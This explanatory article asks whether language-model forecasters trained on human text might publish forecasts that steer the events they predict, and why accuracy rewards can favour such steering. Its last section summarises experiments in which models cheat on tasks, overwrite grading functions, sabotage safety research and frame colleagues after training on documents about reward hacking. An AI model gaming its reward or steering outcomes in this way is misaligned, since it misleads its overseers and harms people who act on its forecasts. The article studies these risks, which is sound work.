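# Does pretraining on human text make language-model forecasters likely to steer the events they forecast?

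## What is a steering forecast, and why might a language model learn to make one?

A steering forecast is a forecast whose publication moves the outcome toward the forecast. A bank run is the usual example. Suppose a newspaper runs a widely read language model that puts the chance of a certain bank failing this month at 80 per cent. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in and cannot repay everyone at once, so depositors who see the forecast and expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first. If enough of them do, the bank fails and the forecast counts as a good one, even if the bank was sound before the forecast appeared. The example of the newspaper and its readers comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a 2023 paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues that models the case mathematically.

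A steering forecast need not be intentional. A program that printed "80 per cent" because of a misplaced decimal point would still make a steering forecast if depositors believed it. *Deliberate steering* means choosing a steering forecast because of its expected effect on the outcome. A *persuasive forecast* is one whose wording or reasons make readers more likely to believe it and act on it. A persuasive forecast need not steer, since a vivid warning of traffic on the motorway can send drivers elsewhere and leave the motorway clear.

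A *self-fulfilling forecast*, or *fixed point*, is one that equals the true probability of the event after the forecast is published. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which any forecast that helps to bring about its event counts as self-fulfilling. Suppose the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if no forecast is published. A forecast of 80 per cent that raises the chance to 50 per cent is a steering forecast but not a fixed point, because it doesn't match the resulting chance. A forecast of 90 per cent that raises the chance to 90 per cent is both. A forecast of 10 per cent that leaves the chance unchanged is a fixed point but not a steering forecast.

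*Performative prediction* is the general name for prediction where the published prediction affects what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" such as "I apologize" does something rather than describing something. Perdomo and colleagues brought the word into machine learning in 2020. A performative prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, while a high predicted chance of readmission can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

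### AI forecasters and their readers in late 2026

Machine forecasters already have real audiences. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, tools and subsidiary agents. Alexander asked one, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a question prompted by a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It put the probability at 7 per cent and came with 212 sources and a page of reasons, including that the project's budget was probably far too small. If a donor found those reasons convincing and kept his money, the true probability would fall toward the forecast.

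Such systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls people with outstanding forecasting records superforecasters, and ForecastBench regularly compares AI systems with them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI systems scored 68.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). On that index, answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50, perfect forecasts score 100, and ordinary people average 62.8.

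The human baseline in that comparison dates from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by scoring humans and bots head to head. In its summer 2026 results, published on 1 December, ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap was indistinguishable from chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places.

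Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did markedly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rank them below top superforecasters on such questions. A forecaster needs this skill to steer deliberately, because it has to predict what readers will do if they see a particular number, but it can steer unintentionally without it.

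Some readers of these forecasts are traders. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the probabilities and reasoning of three commercial systems alongside human experts' probabilities. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, links to the company's public pages on whether the NASDAQ index will lose at least 65 per cent from its peak before the end of 2030 and on who will win a Senate race in Michigan. Investors and voters could react to a forecast they trusted, though nobody has shown that these pages affected either event.

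### How a language model comes to forecast

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. Every possible answer to a question therefore has some probability, including answers that no developer imagined, though most answers have a tiny one.

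Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of human writing. They score the model by the logarithm of that probability. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score as long as the report cannot affect the event. The model's predictions cannot change the pretraining text because it already exists, so pretraining does not reward influence, however many influential forecasts the text contains.

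Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as examples of instructions carried out correctly. A program gets an answer from the finished model by sampling, which means drawing tokens one at a time at random according to their probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A *rollout* is one complete sampled answer, including its reasoning and final probability.

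Reinforcement learning then works on the rollouts. The model produces several rollouts on the same question (a *group*), a rule gives each one a reward, and the training procedure makes the better-rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. For a forecaster, a natural choice is the *Brier reward*, which is minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The procedure can strengthen only the kinds of rollout that appear in the sample, so it matters how often the model produces a given kind before reinforcement learning starts. That share of rollouts is the *prior rate*. If two rollouts in a thousand are steering forecasts at that point, their prior rate is 0.2 per cent.

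Without a constraint, reinforcement learning can move a model far from where it began, sometimes toward strange text that happens to score well. Many developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, the *reference policy*, and subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The *KL coefficient*, written β, sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the reward. The reference policy is usually a model already trained to follow instructions or to reason, so staying close to it does not necessarily mean staying close to the raw pretrained model. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, not on what the text is about, so if the reference policy already produces steering forecasts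 at some rate, keeping that rate adds no penalty.

### Why influence pays

Let a forecaster state the probability p for an event whose true probability is q. With probability q the event happens and the reward is −(1 − p)²; otherwise the reward is −p². The average works out as

expected reward = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The squared term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, and it vanishes when p equals q. The other term, −q(1 − q), is the penalty from the event's own uncertainty. A forecaster with no influence on the event can't change q, so it maximizes its expected reward by reporting honestly, which is why the Brier reward is a proper scoring rule.

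If publication can move q, the forecaster can reduce the uncertainty itself. An honest forecast of an event with a probability of 0.5 receives an average reward of −0.25. If the forecaster moves the probability to 0.9 and reports 0.9, the average rises to −0.09. That gain of 0.16 is as much as a forecaster would get by correcting an error of 40 percentage points, and the two forecasts are equally honest. Moving the probability down to 0.1 would give the same average reward, since the reward has no term for whether the bank survives.

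Raising an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 improves a forecaster's expected score by 0.01, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.07. A forecaster therefore gains most from its influence when the event already leans one way and the forecast can push it further.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a score-maximising report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the event's probability once the forecast has had its effect. Readers therefore can't rely on the reported number, even as a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose, in an example similar to those they simulate, that 0.7 is the only fixed point and that each ten points added to the forecast adds three points to the event's true probability. Reporting 0.7 scores −0.21. Reporting 0.85 raises the true probability to only 0.745, so the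 report is wrong by more than ten points, but it scores −0.201 because the event has become more predictable, which outweighs the loss of accuracy.

Their bank makes the point more starkly. They let the probability of a run depend on the published probability p through the curve

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier reward an honest calm forecast of 0.1 and an honest alarming forecast of 0.9 earn exactly the same, −0.09. But the best report on the whole curve is 1, a flat announcement that the run is certain. It makes the probability of a run 0.946 and earns −0.054, while the best report on the calm side earns about −0.078. Nothing about banks in general follows from this, since the mirror image of the curve would favour calm. It does show that the reward can favour a panic for no better reason than the shape of the public's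 reaction.

Changing the scoring rule is only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report is arbitrarily close to the truth, but the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring reports under the Brier reward were on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

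Sometimes there is no fixed point. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death exceeds 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Any forecast above 70 per cent is too high because it triggers the extra care, and any forecast at or below 70 per cent is too low because it doesn't. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which leaves the patient without the extra care. It scores −0.13, against roughly −0.41 for a slightly higher forecast.

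These results describe what a reward favours, which a training method may or may not find. Oesterheld and colleagues also study methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while improving the forecast, then publish the new forecast and repeat. Under suitable conditions, such methods settle on a fixed point that depends on where they start. On the bank's curve, a forecaster that starts a little below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, while one that starts a little above drifts up to 0.9 and helps to cause a run, although no step rewards influence. Reinforcement learning on live questions differs because the published forecast may have changed the outcome used to calculate the reward. If the questions were resolved before training began, no rollout can have affected their outcomes.

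### How a forecaster could steer without training for it

Developers don't usually set out to reward a forecast's effect on the world, but Hudson lists several ways performative prediction could arise anyway. A model that searches over candidate forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score will favour those that make the event more predictable, which is deliberate steering in the terms used above. Models could also be selected by something other than gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment that trains most models. A company might train many versions and keep the best scorers, or customers might choose the forecaster with the best record, without anyone knowing that influence produced the record. Hudson also allows for the possibility that powerful models will be produced by a process other than gradient-based updating.

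The remaining route is generalisation, which is the most relevant to pretraining. A model is trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not affect events, and is then used where they can. It could learn to state what will probably happen, or to state whatever will come true once stated. These two habits give identical answers on historical questions and differ only once people start to read the forecasts. Good results in training therefore do not show which habit the model has learned.

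Historical data could make the troublesome generalisation more likely if they include examples of other predictors' influence. Histories of banking crises describe rumours and the runs that followed them, and the financial press reports a famous investor's warning and, the next day, the fall in the share price. Harford observes that human forecasters often speak in order to shape events, so some of this writing shows deliberate steering. A model might learn to imitate the style, producing confident, alarming forecasts in the contexts where such text usually has them. Or it might learn how announcements affect crowds' behaviour, which would matter little in ordinary samples but a great deal if the model also searched for high-scoring answers.

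So far this is a conjecture with a plausible mechanism. Hudson lists generalisation as a possibility but doesn't measure how often it happens. His experiments, in a toy environment, test a remedy in which forecasters compete for a fixed total of reward. The same historical record contains many warnings that proved wrong because people heeded them, and many forecasts that nobody acted on, so a model could learn the opposite lesson or none.

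Generalisation, unlike search, requires no plan. A steering forecast could simply be one of the answers the model gives when asked, at a frequency set by its training. Whether an answer steers also depends on who reads it and how easily the event can be influenced, so any estimate of that frequency has to assume an audience. For a given audience, the danger depends on two things. The first is how often a model trained on human text makes steering forecasts before reinforcement learning. The second is whether, once reinforcement learning begins to reward accuracy, a KL penalty keeps the model near that rate or a gain of about 0.16 per question can make a rare kind of answer common.

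## What does written text say about forecasts that change outcomes?

The text a model was trained on partly determines how often we should expect it to steer events through its forecasts, before we test it. Some of that text describes how an announcement changed an outcome, and some is itself an attempt to change one, such as a central bank's statement about future interest rates. A few documents show an author deliberately choosing a forecast for its effect and explaining the reasoning. Researchers test whether models imitate any of this by training them on chosen documents.

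### Bank runs

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The essay opens with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. Some depositors hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and becomes true because people act on it. Steering forecasts are a broader category because they may be right from the start. For example, a warning that a shaky bank will collapse also steers if it hastens the collapse.

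Merton adds that the prophet will afterwards cite the collapse as proof that he was right. If the people who wrote about a bank run believed the rumour, their account presents it as an ordinary, successful forecast, and a model trained on that account gets no sign from it that the forecast helped cause the collapse.

Merton's depositors were wrong about the bank. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows that a run needs no mistake about the bank's assets, only a belief about what other depositors will do. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into projects that return $1.50 per dollar next year, but only $1 per dollar if it pulls out early. It promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws this year, and those who wait share whatever is left. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out $30, the remaining $70 grows to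 $105, and each of the 75 who waited gets $1.40, which is more than they would have got by withdrawing. If everyone else tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 83 people in full, and a depositor who waits gets nothing.

At 50 withdrawals, depositors who wait get exactly $1.20, the same as those who withdraw. A forecast that persuades 26 patient depositors to join the 25 who need cash therefore gives all the others a reason to run. The bank's accounts don't determine whether a run happens. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that any signal everyone can see might decide it, such as a negative government forecast or even sunspots. They also show that deposit insurance can remove the reason to run, and a forecast of failure would then be much less able to cause one.

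Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, when many of its deposits were above the insured limit. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) measured Twitter's part in the distress that spread to other American banks. They used about 5.4 million tweets about listed banks' shares, according to Fortune (2023). Banks with high exposure to Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during it. (A June 2023 version of the paper put the gap at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks.) Heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours also predicted further losses, especially at banks already vulnerable to a run.

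Negative sentiment, by contrast, did not amplify the risk of a run. Attention mattered instead, particularly when users retweeted a message widely. The study can't fully separate tweets that caused losses from tweets about trouble that was already coming, and most tweets are not forecasts. If the result carries over to forecasts, though, a plain "30 per cent" seen by a million depositors could do more to cause a run than an alarming page that few people read. Readers then could not tell from tone which forecasts in a corpus steer events.

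### Election forecasts

An election forecast can lead some voters to back the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) and others to rally to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). People can also conclude from a lopsided forecast that their vote won't matter.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied that last reaction in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In their experiments, forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result than forecasts of the vote share did. People can easily confuse the two figures, and a modest lead in votes can mean a very high chance of victory. In a game in which casting a vote cost money, players voted less often when the stated odds heavily favored one side. The researchers argue that such forecasts affect the leading side more. If so, forecasting a candidate's victory makes it less likely. They suggest that this may have hurt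 Hillary Clinton in 2016, but the experiments cannot show whether it did.

Voters in some French overseas territories used to go to the polls after the media had published exit-poll results from mainland France. Morton, Muller and colleagues compared turnout before and after a legal reform ended this (*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, 2015). They estimate that knowing the results lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. The effect on turnout is large, but these voters knew how most of the country had voted, which is much stronger information than a forecast a month before polling day.

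### Announcements that aim to move an outcome

Central banks publish forecasts of their own behaviour, a practice known as forward guidance. In August 2011, for example, the US Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low at least through mid-2013. The rate on a two-year loan roughly equals the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over those two years, so an announcement like this makes borrowing cheaper straight away if lenders believe it. It can also backfire if people conclude that the central bank expects a weak economy and so spend less.

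Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known announcement of this sort in July 2012, when investors feared that the euro would break up. He promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it and added, "believe me, it will be enough." The bank then announced a programme for buying the bonds of governments in trouble. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (2014), estimate that these announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year borrowing costs by about two percentage points, while German and French costs hardly moved, even though the bank had bought no bonds under the programme. Investors believed Draghi because his bank could create the money to keep the promise. A language model can reproduce his sentence without the means to keep such a promise, so a forecast worded like his won't necessarily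 change the outcome.

Analysts' price targets, which forecast where a share will trade in about a year, are harder to classify. Brav and Lehavy found in *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Target Prices* (2003) that share prices tend to move within days in the direction of a revised target. An analyst may want that reaction or may simply be passing on what she has learned about the company, and her note would look much the same in either case. The intent behind campaign polling memos is clearer. A campaign sends donors and reporters a memo about a poll that shows its candidate could win, and the resulting donations make victory more likely. The campaign can withhold a bad poll, so the memos that become public tend to favor the sponsor.

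### Authors who choose a forecast for its effect

An author who wants readers to believe a forecast has good reason not to publish the motive for it, so explicit records of why the author chose it tend to appear later, in memoirs, court documents and minutes. The Federal Reserve, for example, releases full transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, in which officials argue over how investors will react to a phrase or a date. Training on these transcripts would expose a model to the candidate wordings, the expected reactions and the final choice together.

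Everyday writing contains simpler cases, such as a teacher telling a student that she will fail in the hope that she will study, or a public-health official describing an epidemic in frightening terms so that people will stay at home. Both choose their forecasts for effect, but they want the forecasts to be wrong. By the definitions used here, this is not deliberate steering, because it moves the outcome away from the forecast. A reward for accuracy would penalize a model that copied them, but could reward one that copied the campaign memo.

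### The Citrini scenario, February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have displaced huge numbers of office workers, unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Citrini called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

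The next day, shares in several companies named in the essay fell sharply. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6 per cent, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa lost 4 per cent or more. The S&P 500 lost 1 per cent. Oninvest reports that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had known stocks would react. If that is true, the essay moved prices without his intending it.

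Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, but Vlastelica and Ford also mention an Anthropic blog post offering its Claude Code tool for modernizing COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines. The investor Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies. The Associated Press story, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), attributes the fall to a new 15 per cent tariff and general fears about AI, and does not mention Citrini. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* only that the essay "may have played a role".

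The named companies fell further than the index, which suggests that the essay led some investors to sell. This is weak evidence, because investors already thought AI might hurt those companies, so they would have fallen furthest on any day of AI worries. Prices moved briefly in the direction of the scenario, before the S&P 500 rose 0.8 per cent on Tuesday, but that isn't evidence that the essay made mass unemployment in 2028 any more likely. A forecast that gets enough attention to move a market also attracts people with reasons to dispute it. Later that week, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year.

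### Warnings that prevent the harm

In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The inhabitants repent, the city survives and Jonah is furious. In a footnote, Merton called this kind of prophecy a "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside as important but outside his subject.

The predictions about Nineveh and the Last National Bank had different effects because of what frightened people did in each case. Depositors who withdraw their money make a bank's failure more likely, whereas drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam make the jam less likely. The same alarming forecast can therefore help cause the predicted event in one setting and help prevent it in another, and a forecaster has to understand the setting to know which will happen.

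In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The government imposed a lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died in the first wave. Some commentators then cited the estimate as a failed prediction, although it applied only if nobody acted. It is uncertain how much the estimate contributed to the lower death toll, since people had begun to stay at home before the lockdown.

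Public forecasts can still be accurate despite such reactions. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* both proved this in 1954. Suppose a candidate would win 58 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her share by 0.6 points because some of her supporters stay at home. A forecast of 58 per cent would be wrong because it would lower her share to 53.2, but a forecast of 55 would be right because it would lower her share by three points, to 55.

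Let P be the published share and f(P) the share that the candidate gets once voters have seen it. When P is 0, f(P) − P cannot be negative, and when P is 100, it cannot be positive. If f has no sudden jumps, the difference must be zero for some P from 0 to 100. That value is a fixed point, where the forecast comes true. Simon proved that a fixed point exists using a more general theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Grunberg and Modigliani used the same reasoning to prove that one exists for prices, where a forecast of a high price leads farmers to plant more, which brings the price down.

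To find a forecast that will still be accurate after she publishes it, the pollster has to know how voters will react, which she would also need to know to steer them. When there are several such fixed points, as on the bank's curve in Oesterheld and colleagues' model, she can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Writing that explains how to forecast honestly when the public reacts to forecasts therefore also explains how to choose among outcomes.

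The proof fails if the response to a forecast jumps, as it does at the threshold in Hudson's intensive care unit. A forecaster can avoid that problem by giving a separate probability for each possible decision, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) propose in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several paths of emissions. These conditional forecasts can stay correct whatever readers decide, if the forecast affects the event only through the decision.

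Forecasters can still have an incentive to steer when they give a conditional forecast for each possible action. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, an honest pair of conditional forecasts earns a Brier reward of −0.25, while a slightly false pair earns −0.21 because it tips the decision toward the action whose result is easier to predict.

### How common is such writing?

No one seems to have published a count of any of these kinds of writing in an open training corpus. Existing resources could help researchers make one. The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, in 2023. The search engine infini-gram counts exact phrases across corpora of that size, and OLMoTrace finds passages of training text that match a model's output word for word.

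Counting phrases would reveal little about how written text treats forecasts that change outcomes. A search for "self-fulfilling prophecy" would find school essays on Oedipus and dating advice, but miss a polling memo that doesn't use the phrase. It would also miss some of the scholarship. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, points out that later writers gave Merton's idea other names, including the "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction".

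Researchers could instead draw documents at random and classify them by hand or with a model. If one document in 10,000 were an attempt to influence an outcome, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, give or take six. Many of the classifications would rest on guesses about motive, and a forecast alone would rarely show whether publishing it had changed anything. Even a small share could be a lot of text, since one millionth of Dolma is three million tokens, or more than twenty novels.

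### Why the record favours striking effects

Written accounts of forecasts overrepresent the influential ones, because a forecast that changes nothing is usually not newsworthy. The Citrini essay led to articles in Bloomberg and Fortune and to Krugman's comparison with the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, while many other forecasts from the same weekend drew no such coverage. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the sell-off might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", a novelty that was itself a reason to write about the sell-off.

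Prediction markets offer a rare way to measure this preference. On Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) reports that in the three days after a market's price moved by at least five points, news articles cited its odds about a third more often than in comparable periods for the same market. Markets that moved also drew more citations than matched markets that did not.

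Journalists notice when a forecast moves, but they don't report most moves. Only 2,313 of the 44,976 jumps in price, or about 5 per cent, fell in a period with even one relevant article. The study concerns changes in forecasts rather than their effects, so it supports the general point only indirectly.

This preference can badly distort the record when the striking cases are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 published forecasts change an outcome, and that writers later discuss half of those ten but only one in a thousand of the rest. The record then contains five accounts of forecasts that changed an outcome and about ten of forecasts that didn't. A reader who relied on these accounts would conclude that about a third of forecasts change outcomes, when the true figure is one in a thousand.

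Commentary on forecasts that change outcomes probably underrepresents self-defeating ones the most, because the events they prevent leave little to write about. A bank run leaves queues, photographs and an official inquiry, but when a warning prevents a traffic jam, there is no jam to describe and the warning looks like a mistake. The forecasts themselves are less skewed than the commentary, because weather reports, match previews and routine earnings estimates enter a corpus whether or not anybody reacts to them. These surely outnumber the famous warnings many times over.

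## Does reading about such forecasts make a model more likely to imitate them?

A language model can correctly answer questions about how a forecast of failure may start a bank run without tending to write such forecasts. The prior rate measures this tendency. Pretraining on financial history almost certainly enables a model to answer the questions, but it is less clear whether it also produces the tendency. In the experiments below, researchers trained models on documents about other behaviour, such as cheating in programming tasks, and then counted how often the models behaved that way. None of the experiments tested forecasts.

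### The case for imitation and the case against

A pretrained model continues a text roughly as the people who write such texts would. Given the opening of a campaign's memo to donors, it will probably forecast victory, because campaigns do. Often the opening doesn't reveal who wrote it, so the model's continuations reflect the mix of people who might have. Suppose that 5 per cent of those who write "The chance that this bank fails is" are short sellers, who profit if the bank's shares fall, and that 90 per cent of them name a figure above 50 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. Even with no aim of its own, a model that imitated this mix faithfully would name such a figure in 6.4 per cent of its continuations (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02), and about 70 per cent of those would be imitations of short sellers.

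Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, may not change such habits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that post-training covers a far narrower range of contexts than pretraining. If few post-training examples involve forecasts that readers act on, a model's habits in making such forecasts would still come mostly from pretraining.

The main argument against a link is that a forecasting system's prompt doesn't look like a short seller's report. It asks for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and most people who write in that form are tournament forecasters and researchers, who start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened) and adjust it. If short sellers make up 0.1 per cent of the plausible authors rather than 5 per cent, only 2.1 per cent of continuations give a probability above 50 per cent,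 and only about one in 23 of those imitates a short seller.

Post-training also rewards a neutral, helpful manner. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls pretraining "a minority influence" on misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator or other science-fiction AIs. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychological experiments. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the average loss of resemblance to people after post-training grew from a standardised difference of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, so post-training seems to weaken imitation of people without ending it. The loss was among the largest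 in reasoning tasks, where training for correct answers may overwrite human biases.

Even a plainly worded forecast can steer the event it predicts. Imitation therefore matters most for persuasive forecasts, where the model would have to copy an author's wording, and for deliberate steering, where it would have to copy an author's reasons for choosing a number.

### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. Deliberately steering events to earn a higher Brier reward is closely related, because the developers want the model to predict events, but it can also raise its reward by influencing them.

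In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking is enough to produce it. At Anthropic, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, which always hacks its rewards when it can in one set (149.9 million tokens) and never does in the other (92.3 million tokens). The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. The researchers then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

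Their largest model cheated on 4.7 per cent of tasks before this training, 9.1 per cent after reading that Claude cheats, and 3.5 per cent after reading that it doesn't. For Haiku, a small Claude model, the figures were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. One mid-sized model showed no increase, which the researchers could not explain. They also looked for a rarer and more blatant act, overwriting the function that graded the model's code. Haiku attempted this in 0.02 per cent of answers without the documents and 0.09 per cent with them.

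Realistic post-training reduced the overwriting to zero or nearly zero. Milder effects sometimes persisted, including slightly more cheating on the ordinary tasks, though some of these differences may be noise. They persisted more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples somebody else wrote. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so it is less able to replace a habit with something new. Trained forecasters also learn from their own answers.

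In a further test, the researchers took models whose fine-tuning had suppressed nearly all talk of seeking reward, and trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those previously trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often. Although this tendency had looked absent before reinforcement learning, it still affected the outcome. The experiment exaggerates the effect of an ordinary corpus because the researchers concentrated a very large number of documents on one subject at the end of pretraining.

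A larger Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), gave a pretrained model documents describing specific ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those cheats were available. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. The documents had not caused this misalignment before reinforcement learning began. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

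*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the clearest case of models learning about a behavior without becoming more likely to imitate it. The researchers repeated the study with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, all openly available, and trained each on about 70,000 documents describing the cheats. The models learned how the cheats worked, but mostly became no more likely to use them unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

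The knowledge began to affect behaviour during reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty and no hint in the prompt, both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The broader misbehaviour varied widely between runs. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the rules, one run of the smaller Olmo model did so 65 per cent of the time and another 39 per cent. Golechha and colleagues therefore reproduced the cheating but only partly reproduced its wider effects. For forecasting, the worry is that a model could score almost zero on a test for steering before reinforcement learning and still have enough knowledge of steering to learn it quickly.

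It is also hard to undo an association that a model already has by training it on documents. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. The researchers hoped this training would let the model learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. Instead, after reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs of the same model without the documents. The model trained on the documents also learned to cheat sooner.

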